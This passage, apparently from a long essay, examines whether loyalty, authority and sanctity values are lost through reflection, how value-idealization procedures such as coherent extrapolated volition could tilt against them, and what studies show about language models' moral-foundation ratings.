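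Another objection draws on Williams's own work on Descartes. If knowledge concerns a world that exists independently of us, people should be able to step back and see how one person's knowledge fits with another's. Knowledge that disappears when they do this looks suspicious. Moore answers that we can recognize knowledge without sharing it. In 1960, for example, people knew that no one had walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, though we can no longer truthfully say that no one has. But the passage of time rules out that judgment permanently, and Moore is much less sure that reflection permanently rules out using a moral concept.

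Even if Williams is right, his argument isn't specific to binding values. His examples of thick concepts include brutality, which belongs to care, and treachery, which belongs to loyalty, and people still use both. Reflection should destroy only concepts that depend on beliefs that turn out to be false. Sanctity concepts may be more vulnerable because they more often involve beliefs about gods or spirits, but this varies by concept.

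Williams also didn't want to restore the old concepts. In *Reply to Simon Blackburn*, he rejects the idea that the Enlightenment was a disaster and says modern people must live without some of the ethical knowledge that traditional societies had. He adds that having more of this knowledge did not necessarily make those societies better off.

### Customs that work for reasons nobody can state

The students interviewed about incest may have had good reasons that they failed to state. A custom might also have a benefit that nobody in the society knows about. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician, warned against relying on each person's small private stock of reason instead of what generations had accumulated. The economist Friedrich Hayek later suggested that groups whose customs happen to work grow and attract imitators, so a rule can spread among people who don't know why it helps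 them.

Henrich makes a similar argument about human evolution. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, point out that foragers settled everywhere from the Arctic to the Australian deserts, even though humans are slow and weak. Henrich thinks inherited know-how made this possible. His best-known example is manioc, a root that can release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solid parts for two days before baking them.

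Suppose a young woman asks why she has to wait, and her mother says only that they have always done it that way. The daughter tries boiling the roots instead. The bitter taste goes away, nobody is sick that evening, and she saves hours of work. But some of the poison remains, and years later her family may develop health problems that nobody connects with the way she prepared the roots.

Henrich also studied a taboo in Fiji that looks more like a sanctity rule. Pregnant and breastfeeding women there avoid sharks, moray eels and some other sea animals that can carry a dangerous toxin. When he asked why, some women said eating shark would give the baby rough skin. A skeptic could easily refute that explanation and persuade women to give up a rule that protects them.

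A person who wants to know whether to follow an unexplained custom could compare its cost with its possible benefit, and keep it if:

*p* × *B* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of a hidden benefit, *B* is the size of the benefit and *C* is the cost of following the custom. If a fast costs someone the equivalent of $50 a year and has a 5 percent chance of bringing benefits worth $2,000, the expected benefit is $100. That is more than the cost, so she should keep fasting. Anyone who drops every custom that people can't explain is treating *p* as zero.

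But harmful customs also survive, so a custom's age doesn't prove that it is useful. The Fore of Papua New Guinea used to honor dead relatives by eating them, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. Symptoms could take decades to appear, so the Fore could not see the harm, just as a Tukanoan cook cannot see the benefit of waiting two days. Other harmful customs last because nobody can safely be the first to stop. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, partly because a girl with unbound feet had trouble finding a husband.

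The possibility of hidden benefits is therefore a good reason to investigate a custom before dropping it, but not to keep it regardless of the findings. Someone who learns about cyanide can look for a quicker way to remove it. A hidden benefit also wouldn't justify sanctity as a value in its own right. If the shark taboo is good because it prevents poisoning, then care justifies it.

### Whether binding values hold groups together

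In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt argues that the binding values of loyalty, authority and sanctity help groups restrain selfishness, so people who weaken them may damage cooperation without meaning to. Henrich has proposed something similar about religion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Joseph Henrich on Cultural Evolution*, he says people long believed in weak and whimsical gods. He is interested in whether later belief in powerful gods, who could reward people after death, helped societies cooperate on a larger scale.

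Haidt relies partly on research by the anthropologist Richard Sosis, who studied 200 nineteenth-century American communes. Haidt reports that 39 percent of the religious communes still existed after twenty years, compared with 6 percent of the secular ones. Sosis and Eric Bressler then looked at what 83 communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol or cutting ties with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but in secular communes the demands made no difference. Haidt concludes that sacrifices hold a group together best when its members consider them sacred.

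But people chose which commune to join, so strict religious communes may have attracted more committed members. Communes also need an unusual amount of trust because members share their work and property. Most people today can cooperate with strangers through contracts and courts, without sharing a faith. And a commune may survive either because its members are happy or because they are afraid to leave.

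Research on life satisfaction supports part of Haidt's claim. Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam surveyed the same Americans in 2006 and 2007. Among people who attended services every week, 33 percent of those with three to five close friends in their congregation were extremely satisfied with their lives, compared with 19 percent of those with none. Private prayer and belief explained little once the researchers took attendance and these friendships into account. But the friendships mattered mainly to people with a strong religious identity, so joining a secular club might not have the same effect.

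The benefits also seem to depend on where people live. Ed Diener, Louis Tay and David Myers (2011) found that religious people were happier than others mainly in countries where life is hard. In Denmark, one of the most secular countries, people are unusually likely to say that most people can be trusted.

Haidt's supporters could say that Danes are still benefiting from habits their religious ancestors formed. The sociologist Daniel Bell made a similar argument about capitalism, which he thought was using up the older culture it depended on. If Danes were using up inherited trust, it should fall as churchgoing generations die, but it rose between the late 1970s and 2009. Trust could still decline later, but the rise suggests that people can cooperate well for a long time with little religion.

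These studies are about religion, and a congregation offers much more than binding values. Someone who stops going to church may lose friends, music and help when she is ill. To test Haidt's claim directly, researchers would need to check whether people still lose something when they keep those benefits but stop believing their group's rules are sacred.

### G. A. Cohen on keeping what already exists

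The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought some things deserve protection even if they serve no hidden purpose. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias toward keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen gives three grounds for this bias: we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, we can value it because of its relation to us, and we should accept some things as given instead of trying to improve everything.

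In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) illustrate the first ground by imagining that Michelangelo could destroy his *David* and use the material to make a better statue of Eve. Cohen would keep *David*. A bride who keeps her wedding dress when she could buy a more beautiful one illustrates the second. Similarly, a congregation might keep its fast even if a monthly day of volunteering would do slightly more good.

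Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, expresses the bias as a formula. If *x* is the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that *x* gets for already existing, people should make the switch only if:

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

Suppose the fast is worth 100 points and gets 15 more because it already exists. A program worth 120 would justify replacing it, but a volunteering day worth 110 would not. If the congregation chooses the volunteering day anyway, that also gets 15 extra points once it exists, for a total of 125. The congregation should then keep it rather than switch to the better program, even though choosing it was a mistake.

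The formula also makes it hard to justify bringing anything back. If a congregation gave up its fast last month for something slightly better, Cohen's bias now favors keeping the replacement. *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (Quigley, 2024) notes that Cohen accepted this consequence but saw it as a shortcoming. This consequence is awkward for people who want to revive a tradition, since they often feel that the change itself was the mistake.

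Bader also applies the bias to bad things. Suppose a school has a humiliating initiation worth −10, and the bias makes it count as 3 points worse because it already exists, for a total of −13. Replacing it with an initiation worth −12 then looks like an improvement. Once the school adopts the new one, it counts as −15, so replacing it with one worth −14 looks like an improvement too. The school could keep making such changes while its initiations get steadily worse. Cohen could avoid this by applying the bias only to good things, but he would have to explain why existing matters only for them.

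Quigley thinks the bias comes from attachment. People grow attached to things they know well, and losing them hurts. The attachment continues after the thing is gone, which explains why people want to bring back something they recently lost. It fades as they get used to the replacement. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, explains many of Cohen's examples differently, arguing that an object's history can be part of its value. A new custom then can't have all the value of an old one, so someone who keeps the old one may not be giving up any value.

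Quigley defends attachment partly because people who always look for something better are rarely content. But if someone compares her marriage with every alternative and stays only because leaving would make her less content, she has already lost much of that contentment. The benefit depends on not making the comparison, as it does for the friend who refuses to work out his price.

Cohen's argument could justify preserving a particular thing that people cherish, such as one congregation's fast. It does not extend to binding values in general, because people don't cherish a country's average sanctity score. Cohen also held that justice always overrides the bias toward keeping existing things of value, so his argument does not defend a custom that subordinates women or servants. Nor does preserving something rule out changing it. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity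 but not to stay exactly as it was. A congregation might likewise let women lead worship and still be the same congregation.

### Robin Hanson's worry about cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson worries that modern societies are changing their values without finding out whether the new ones work. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarizes a 2024 talk in which he argued that competition between cultures matters more than change within them, because it weeds out cultures whose customs don't work. But there are now far fewer cultures, and famine and war destroy fewer of them. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes his view that culture stays on course only if variety and selection are strong enough relative to drift and changes in the environment.

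A simple model shows why selection would matter. Suppose a society's values change by one random step each generation, and nothing pulls them back towards what works. After *t* generations, the typical distance from the starting point is:

step size × √*t*

After 25 generations, the society would typically be five steps away. With selection, societies that wandered too far would fail or copy more successful neighbors.

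In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* (2024), Hanson argues that reason does not drive most of these changes in norms. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that people are now less willing to follow rituals unless they can see how doing so serves some deeper goal. They work out more of their behavior for themselves and take only very general goals from their culture. If those goals are mistaken, the mistake will affect almost everything they do. Hanson considers falling birth rates the clearest evidence of maladaptive change.

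Some critics object to the word "drift," which in biology means change without selection. They argue that ideas still face strong selection, but for how well they spread among friends and strangers rather than how well they serve families. In Eriksson and Strimling's model, for example, the arguments that persuade more people win. Random drift also wouldn't explain why opinion moved in the same direction on so many issues. Hanson's worry remains, though, because an idea can persuade people and still harm them.

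Hanson's claim that cultural variety has declined is also doubtful for values, because Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values have diverged. Hanson could reply that countries with different opinions may still have similar schools, markets and media that make them vulnerable in the same ways, but he would then need evidence of those similarities.

Other critics doubt that "maladaptive" means much when applied to values. A society in which women have two children instead of seven may spread its culture less effectively but still be a better place to live. Some old norms may also have lost their purpose as conditions changed, in which case dropping them is sensible. To show that weaker binding values are a loss, Hanson would have to show that people end up worse off, not only that their culture may shrink.

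### Telling a loss from a change that people regret

A retired headmaster may regret that pupils no longer stand up when he walks in. He might miss calm, orderly classrooms, or only his own importance. The pupils may not regret the change, but they have still lost something if lessons are now so noisy that they learn less. We therefore can't tell whether something of value was lost just from whether people regret the change.

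Regret also fades. If Quigley is right about attachment, a grandmother will miss the fast she grew up with, while her granddaughter will be attached to whatever replaced it. Each prefers the custom she knows, so neither preference is good evidence about which was better.

People who have lived both with and without religion could provide better evidence, but those who leave a religion or convert to one have usually chosen the life they prefer. Researchers could instead study congregations that closed for reasons unrelated to their members' beliefs, such as an unsafe building. They could compare these with similar congregations that stayed open and check after ten years whether members still visited each other when ill. If members of the closed congregations were lonelier, and clubs or neighbors hadn't provided similar support, even someone who doesn't value sanctity could recognize the loss.

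Other losses are harder to measure. Suppose a woman who gave up the idea of sacrilege years ago sees tourists posing for jokey photographs on a mass grave. If she can explain what is wrong by pointing to the grieving families, she has lost little more than a word. But she may have given up a concept she needs if she thinks the photographs would be wrong even with no relatives left to mind, and "disrespectful" seems too weak.

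It would also help to know whether people still regret losing a custom once they learn what others went through because of it. The headmaster might stop missing the old discipline if former pupils told him how frightened they had been. The grandmother could hear every complaint about the fast, agree that nobody should have to keep it, and still miss walking home from church with hungry neighbors on Good Friday.

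## How the pattern would bias a procedure that idealizes human values

Philosophers have proposed idealizing human values by working out what people would value if they knew every relevant fact and reasoned without mistakes. A grandmother who hears every complaint about a fast, thinks it over and still misses it has done something similar on a small scale. If a step in such a procedure weakens loyalty, authority and sanctity for reasons unrelated to their merits, the result will be biased towards care and fairness, whatever people ought to value.

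### The main procedures

The usual argument for idealizing starts with a desire based on a false belief. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post that the LessWrong user crazy88 co-wrote, describes someone who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it holds water, when it holds bleach. What is good for him seems to be what he would want if he knew what was in the glass. But a fully informed person would not want to look up when a film starts, because he would already know, and the actual person may need to. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asks what the informed version would want the actual person to want.

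Philosophers call this an ideal-advisor theory. In Michael Smith's version, the advisor also makes the person's desires more coherent, and Smith expects fully rational people to end up agreeing. Roderick Firth's older theory starts from how an impartial observer who knew all the nonmoral facts would react, not from anyone's desires.

In Richard Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, a person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, and any desires that remain afterward count as rational. A man who craves praise because his father never gave him any might find that the craving fades. In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous, a person compares her judgments about particular cases with general principles and adjusts both until they fit.

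In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a first goal for an artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape the world. The AI would model what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up longer together. It would act only where those wishes agree strongly enough.

| Procedure | Starts from | What it does | When it stops | How it combines people |
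|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firth's ideal observer | No one's desires in particular | Imagines an informed, impartial and consistent observer | When the observer approves or disapproves | Assumes that all such observers would react alike |
| Railton's ideal adviser | One person's desires and situation | Adds vivid information and removes errors of reasoning | When the adviser says what the person should want | Counts everyone's interests equally, in a separate account of what is morally right |
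| Smith's ideal adviser | One person's desires | Adds true beliefs and makes the desires coherent | When the person is fully rational | Expects rational people to agree |
| Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy | One person's desires | Exposes the desires to facts, over and over | When the desires stop changing | Asks separately which moral code rational people would support |
| Reflective equilibrium | Considered judgments and principles | Adjusts each to fit the other | When they fit | Has no fixed rule, so people may end up in different places |
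| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive | Adds knowledge, better thinking, self-improvement and shared growth | When the result is clear enough to act on, or to design a better procedure | Weighs how many people agree and how strongly |

### Design choices that would weaken binding values

Of these steps, adding facts carries the least risk of bias. Suppose Miriam, an Orthodox Jew, keeps the Sabbath because she believes God commanded it. If she is right, a procedure that adds knowledge will turn well-informed atheists into believers. Otherwise she may stop keeping it, but only because one of her reasons was false.

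Designers might predict what a wiser Miriam would value by looking at people who already reason well. If they modeled her as three standard deviations more analytic and applied the average correlations from the American samples, they would lower her predicted sanctity and authority scores by 0.69 standard deviations, her loyalty score by 0.54 and her care score by only 0.21.

That would be a plain error, because it treats a difference between people as an effect of reasoning. The answer would also depend on whose data they used. With Yilmaz and Alper's figures for non-WEIRD countries, her binding values would barely change. Yudkowsky wants a detailed model of each mind, which would avoid the problem. But he also expects that many individual details may not matter, and a designer who leaves them out will have to replace them with averages.

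A demand for stated reasons would weaken binding values in another way. Reflective equilibrium gives people reason to revise any conviction that fits no principle, and Miriam may be unable to say why she shouldn't write a letter on a Saturday. In the interviews about Julie and Mark, people easily withdrew reasons they still believed. The demand would weaken care less, since few questioners ask why suffering matters.

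Brandt's therapy doesn't ask people for reasons, but someone still has to choose which facts they hear. If a therapist tells a man every day that disgust evolved to protect his ancestors from disease, his disgust at desecration may fade. If the therapist tells a mother every day that her love evolved to spread her genes, her love might fade too. A designer who prescribes only the first treatment will selectively weaken sanctity values.

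Long discussion would add its own bias. In Eriksson and Strimling's model, opinion drifts towards the side with the better harm and fairness arguments, and a thousand simulated years of growing up together would complete that drift. Yudkowsky lets the procedure ignore social forces that people would not want it to extrapolate, such as the appeal of trashy television. But he would base that choice on people's extrapolated wishes, which the discussion may already have changed.

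The tilt can also come from the arithmetic of combining people. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes a 2010 proposal by Tarleton to extrapolate each person separately and then have the results negotiate a joint utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. Suppose Miriam divides 100 points equally among the five foundations, and her secular colleague Owen gives 50 each to care and fairness. Their averages are:

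care = (20 + 50) ÷ 2 = 35, and the same for fairness

sanctity = (20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 10, and the same for loyalty and authority

Miriam's points for fairness and sanctity are equal, so Owen's points decide any conflict between the two. A population with equal numbers of people like Miriam and Owen would therefore settle every such conflict his way. This distorts Miriam's values if she refuses to trade the Sabbath for anything and the designers record her refusal as 20 points, but not if she really does weigh fairness and sanctity equally.

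Finally, the idealized person may no longer live a life in which binding values make sense. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, objects that the limitations these theories remove play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value." Murphy (1999) compares this to Michael Sandel's complaint that the people in Rawls's imagined choice are too "unencumbered" by particular circumstances. An idealized Miriam who is never ill, tired or lonely has less reason to value the neighbors the real Miriam relies on to sit with her when she is ill.

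Yudkowsky rejects the crudest version of this procedure, which would model the person you would become alone in a padded cell. But growing up with all of humanity is very different from growing up in a congregation of eighty people who know your children. Distance from a community can also correct a value, since some people obey their elders only because they can't afford to leave. Designers would have to find out whether Miriam's community had taught her something or had kept her from objecting.

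### Miriam and Owen under two rules

Miriam refuses to work on the Sabbath, defers to her father, and plans to skip her brother's wedding because he is marrying a man. Owen thinks gay couples should be free to marry and has never crossed a picket line. Two rules for idealizing their values give very different results, even if both people learn the same facts.

Under the shared-reasons rule, they keep a commitment only if they can support it with reasons that both accept. Miriam accepts reasons of five kinds: harm, fairness, God's commands, her father's authority and loyalty to her people. Owen accepts three: harm, fairness and loyalty to his union. They can use only the reasons on both lists:

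usable reasons = Miriam's reasons ∩ Owen's reasons = harm and fairness

Under the own-standards rule, each of them revises a commitment the way their own tradition settles disputes. Miriam's tradition has long experience of settling them. For example, rabbis hold that saving a life overrides the Sabbath.

| Commitment | Shared reasons | Own standards |
|---|---|---|
| Miriam does no work on the Sabbath | She takes a day off each week, whenever it suits her | She keeps the Sabbath and works out how it applies to new devices |
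| Miriam defers to her father | She helps him when he is ill and treats his advice like anyone else's | She honors him, unless he tells her to break religious law |
| Miriam stays away from the wedding | She goes | She stays away, unless her community finds its own grounds for going |
| Owen supports same-sex marriage | He still does | He still does |
| Owen never crosses a picket line | He crosses once the strike is lost and nobody would be worse off | He never crosses |

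The shared-reasons rule changes all three of Miriam's commitments and one of Owen's two, and makes them agree about nearly everything. If a designer built this rule into coherent extrapolated volition, the procedure would find strong agreement between them and act on it. Under the own-standards rule, they would still disagree, and the procedure would leave more options open. Much of the agreement would therefore come from the rule rather than from anything Miriam and Owen had discovered about the Sabbath.

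Owen's secular views are only part of the cause. Suppose a devout Hindu who reveres the Ganges took his place. He and Miriam would both value sanctity, but neither would accept the other's sacred things as a reason, so both would lose their sacred commitments. People usually owe loyalty to a particular group, obey particular superiors and revere particular things. Requiring reasons that everyone shares will therefore remove many of these commitments, even if everyone is religious.

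The same rule could remove care. If a man who is indifferent to other people's suffering joined the discussion, harm would no longer count as a usable reason. Designers would surely overrule him to protect care, but they would be doing so because they think he is wrong. Miriam could then ask why they don't overrule Owen about the Sabbath.

The rule has a good defense in politics. If a law forces Owen to close his shop on Saturdays, he can reasonably ask for a reason that doesn't depend on Miriam's religion. That defense is much weaker when the rule is used to decide what Miriam should value in her own life. The own-standards rule has the opposite fault. It lets her keep the Sabbath but may also let her go on treating her brother's marriage as a disgrace.

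### When the changed person approves

It may seem odd to call the procedure biased if the idealized Miriam is glad to have given up the Sabbath. Yudkowsky gives a case where later approval does look like evidence that a change corrected a mistake. Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect people from Steve. In fact Fred hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan, judging it by a standard he already accepts.

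Miriam could change her mind about the wedding in the same way. Suppose she is staying away because she thinks her brother is marrying to spite their parents. If she learns that he isn't, she may conclude by her own standards that she should go. Preserving her old view would not protect her values, because that view rested on a false belief about him.

Her approval is weaker evidence that her values have improved when the procedure has also changed the standards she judges them by. A drug that made her care only about money would leave her glad that she no longer wasted her Saturdays. Most ways of thoroughly changing someone's values, including brainwashing, leave the person approving of the change, so her approval shows only that the new values are stable.

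Asking people beforehand which kinds of reflection they approve of doesn't solve the problem either. A man who grew up in a closed sect may approve only of reflection that keeps him away from outsiders' books. Or Miriam may want both to follow every argument wherever it leads and to stay faithful, and no procedure can fully respect both wishes.

A comparison by the philosopher David Enoch, quoted in a reader's comment on *Against utilitarianism*, the writer Gwern's summary of Sobel's objections, explains the difficulty. People charge a watch's batteries because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the correct time were whatever the watch showed, they wouldn't have that reason to charge it. Likewise, if something is valuable only because an idealized person values it, designers can't defend their way of idealizing her by saying that it tracks the truth about value. They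 need another defense, such as an appeal to what people value now.

*Whose expected value?* cites Joe Carlsmith's argument that there is probably no single privileged way of reflecting. Even the order of events could matter. Miriam might study the history of religion for ten years and then join a warm, learned congregation, or she might join first and study later. She would end up with the same information either way, but if she studied first she might see the congregation as a comforting illusion, and if she joined first she might see the history as a minor puzzle.

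Designers can still look for bias by asking whether the people who now call the change a correction would say the same if long discussion instead made secular liberals devout. Yudkowsky tries something similar by imagining cautious al-Qaeda programmers who worry that they could be wrong and ask what advice they would give an atheist building the same machine. He thinks they would tell the atheist to include everyone and not to trust his present opinions, so Yudkowsky follows that advice himself. But he also hopes they would not look ahead and discover that "we'll all end up as atheists," because they might then be tempted to interfere with a procedure they had agreed to.

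A change in someone's values looks most like a correction when the person could have recognized the reason for it beforehand, and when the same step would weaken care and fairness just as much. Miriam's discovery about her brother meets both conditions, while giving up the Sabbath because Owen doesn't share her reasons meets neither.

### Whether anyone could be informed enough to judge

Ideal-advisor theories assume that one person could know enough about very different lives to compare them. Sobel doubts this. According to crazy88's post on his argument, a person can judge some lives only by living them, but living one can make her unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has experienced a hundred religions as a believer can't then find out what it is like never to have imagined leaving one.

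The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel replies that remembering a life among a thousand others may be very unlike living it. The adviser might remember Miriam's Sabbath as one custom among many, and so fail to understand why she would never give it up. The process might even drive the adviser insane.

Sobel adds that the informed Miriam of one moment may disagree with the informed Miriam of the next, and that it is unclear which to believe. He also argues that an adviser used to near-perfection may think ordinary people so limited that they would be better off dead, as someone might think of himself after a severe brain injury. An adviser with that attitude could easily mistake Miriam's deference to her father for a defect.

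Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, also criticizes the idea that someone could survey all her possible lives from a single viewpoint. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that these theories tie a person's good to her own motivations because she might otherwise have no reason to care about it. But that tie is lost if full information produces an adviser who shares none of Miriam's attachments, and Miriam could then ask why she should listen to that adviser.

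Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never be wrong, which is too much to expect. People judge lives imperfectly all the time, and one reader of the summary points out that a day with a good book is plainly better than a day of being beaten up. This is a good defense of using idealized people as advisers, but it is less reassuring about binding values. If every adviser underrates devotion a little, consulting more of them won't cancel out the error.

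### Safeguards and what they cost

Designers could idealize each person along several paths, such as ten years of philosophy before ten years of religious practice and the reverse, and act only where the results agree. This would reduce the influence of accidents, but not of a flaw that all the paths share:

average error = shared bias + (random error ÷ √number of paths)

If each path of reflection has a shared bias of 0.5 and a typical random error of 0.5, averaging 100 independent paths cuts the random error to 0.05 but leaves the bias at 0.5. Reducing the bias would require paths that differ in what they treat as good reasoning, including some that most people distrust. If one of those paths trains a person to despise outsiders, the designers must either count its result or exclude it on moral grounds.

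Giving the present self a say would stop the procedure from overruling her entirely. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition behind this: the standards for judging someone's life must not be "completely alien" to her own ends. But Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether to abolish slavery at all if it led there. Giving them a veto could have protected their racial prejudice.

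He considers a weaker check, a "Last Judge" who can only approve or reject the final outcome. The programmers could switch the procedure off but not steer it. He would allow them about three attempts, because designers who keep trying until they like the answer are in effect choosing it themselves.

Another compromise would limit how far the procedure may go without the person's consent. Yudkowsky calls a change short-distance if she would readily agree once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. The procedure could make short-distance changes and postpone long-distance ones. The hard cases are medium-distance changes, which she would accept only after extended education and argument. Changes to binding values would often fall into this group, and four years at a university can change those values for reasons that have little to do with good arguments.

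Designers could also give Miriam a say over her own Sabbath but not over her brother's marriage. They can draw this line without assuming that only harm matters, because her brother is also a present self with an equal claim to a say. Someone who believes that a whole community answers to God for what its members do will still object.

People who reflect within their communities would keep the practices that help their values make sense. Miriam's congregation could think through its future together, with its own texts and scholars. But this would harm members with little power, such as a gay teenager or a woman who wants a divorce, because the people who already lead the community would probably decide its standards. A right to leave would help, but a teenager can't easily use it, and someone who leaves may lose her whole family.

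Designers would also have to decide who belongs to which community. Yudkowsky argues that a collective procedure could later decide to give power to individuals, but that if the designers divide power among individuals from the start, nobody can correct a mistake in how they divided it. Dividing power among fixed communities would have the same problem.

Bargaining between views would help people who care intensely about a few things. In a parliamentary model inspired by Nick Bostrom, many extrapolated versions of a person vote and trade. crazy88 and a co-author argue that this model avoids most of Sobel's objections, because no single version has to live every life. A parliament could also include different people's views. Miriam's representatives might then give way on taxes in return for protection of the Sabbath.

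If the procedure idealizes people before they bargain, as Tarleton suggested, nobody may be left who wants to bargain for the Sabbath. The delegates would also need to know which offers insult the other side, since the absolutists in Ginges and colleagues' study became angrier when a peace deal came with money. In Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong and clear wish of 10 percent of humanity can outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 percent. That could protect a small religion, but it could equally protect a small group that hates one, because the strength of a wish doesn't show whether it is good. He also admits that a selfish 80 percent might vote to exclude the other 20 percent.

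A procedure could instead avoid steps that people can't undo. Yudkowsky's first draft of the rules required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. He thinks that if our distant descendants would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, this may not justify making people eat it now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. The same rule would protect shrines and fasts even if only we, or only an idealized person, saw their value.

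Two days later he changed his mind, because rules like these could make it too hard to replace bad arrangements with better ones. That delay prolongs the harm to anyone a prejudice hurts. Caution also doesn't keep every option open, because a custom can lapse while people are still deciding about it. If Miriam's grandchildren decide in sixty years that the Sabbath songs were worth keeping, they may have the words but be unable to find anyone who remembers the tunes.

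## Language models as moral reasoners

If people carry out such a procedure, they may give part of the work to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Miriam might ask one whether her reasons for missing the wedding are sound. A designer might use one to predict what Miriam would value after ten more years of study. If the model gives loyalty, authority and sanctity less weight than she does, it could bias the result no matter how carefully the designers wrote the rules.

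### How 21 models judged 116 violations

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 116 moral vignettes to models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their ratings with those of a national sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

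A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer. For xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, Kirgis used the three most likely ratings (*s*) and their probabilities (*p*):

score = *s*₁*p*₁ + *s*₂*p*₂ + *s*₃*p*₃

If a model gives a 50 percent chance to a rating of 3, 40 percent to 2 and 10 percent to 4, its score is 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.7. The other providers don't reveal these probabilities, so Kirgis averaged ten separate answers instead. The result for each foundation is then:

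difference = average of (model's score − average human score) across that foundation's vignettes

On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more severely than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less severely. The gap was largest for loyalty, especially among OpenAI's models. For almost every provider, larger and more capable models were further from the human baseline.

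Kirgis points out that the study used only one human sample and few questions and responses, and that it cannot identify what caused the differences. The loyalty result may also partly reflect honesty, which companies train models to favor, because the joking employee is telling the truth as well as being disloyal. The human ratings were about ten years older than the models, so some of the gap could reflect changes in American opinion. The main text lists 21 models but an appendix mentions only 16 sets of responses, so it is unclear how many models the size trend is based on. Providers have since released newer models, so the scores describe an earlier generation.

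### Newer models

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used vignettes from the same collection but asked five models which of two violations was worse. They split care into physical and emotional harm. Averaged over all the comparisons, four of the models produced a consistent ranking:

| Model | Violations, from worst to least bad |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Physical harm, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
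| DeepSeek V3.2 | Physical harm, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional harm, authority, loyalty |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Physical harm, liberty, sanctity, fairness, authority, emotional harm, loyalty |

Loyalty came last, as Kirgis's results would suggest, but every model ranked sanctity above fairness. These rankings don't show how the models differ from people. In an earlier study, most people also ranked physical harm worst and loyalty least bad, and people had already rated the physical-harm vignettes as more serious.

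The rankings are also unstable. Wasson and colleagues divided the vignettes into six levels of severity and presented each pair in both orders. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the order changed the ranking or whether there was a consistent ranking. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm worst in one order and second-least bad in the other. An average can therefore suggest a settled hierarchy of values that the individual answers don't support.

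In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire to six small models and compared their scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. Three models failed an attention check. On a scale from 6 to 36, Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, compared with 26.7 and 27.0 for the Norwegians, but it scored close to the Norwegians on the binding values of loyalty, authority and sanctity. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B scored 26.7 on sanctity, well above the Norwegian average of 20.0.

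A short instruction to answer as an ordinary Norwegian brought the three attentive models 44 to 77 percent closer to the Norwegian average. If Miriam mentioned in her question that she was Orthodox, a model's answer might well give the Sabbath a different weight.

Models may also treat loyalty differently when they have to decide what to do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) examined decisions such as whether to report a crime committed by a close friend or relative. The weight models gave to loyalty tended to match human judgments, but the weight they gave to care tended to conflict with them.

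### Other countries and languages

Most of these comparisons use Western samples, so a model could match them and still misrepresent people elsewhere. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the MFQ-2 to ten American and ten Chinese models, in English and Chinese. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Asking in Chinese or telling the model it was from China reduced the difference only slightly.

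Care partly explains why the models' answers leaned American. The models and the American participants rated care highest, while the Chinese participants gave it only average ratings. By the published estimates, leaving out the care questions would shrink the lean by about a third (.056 ÷ .175). Leaving out the loyalty or authority questions made the lean larger, so the models' resemblance to Americans did not come from their answers about those values.

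The language of the questionnaire can still change a model's answers. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that when the same models answered it in six languages, care scored fairly high in most languages, but scores for the other values varied considerably. The researchers treat these scores as a diagnostic, not as direct evidence of what the models value.

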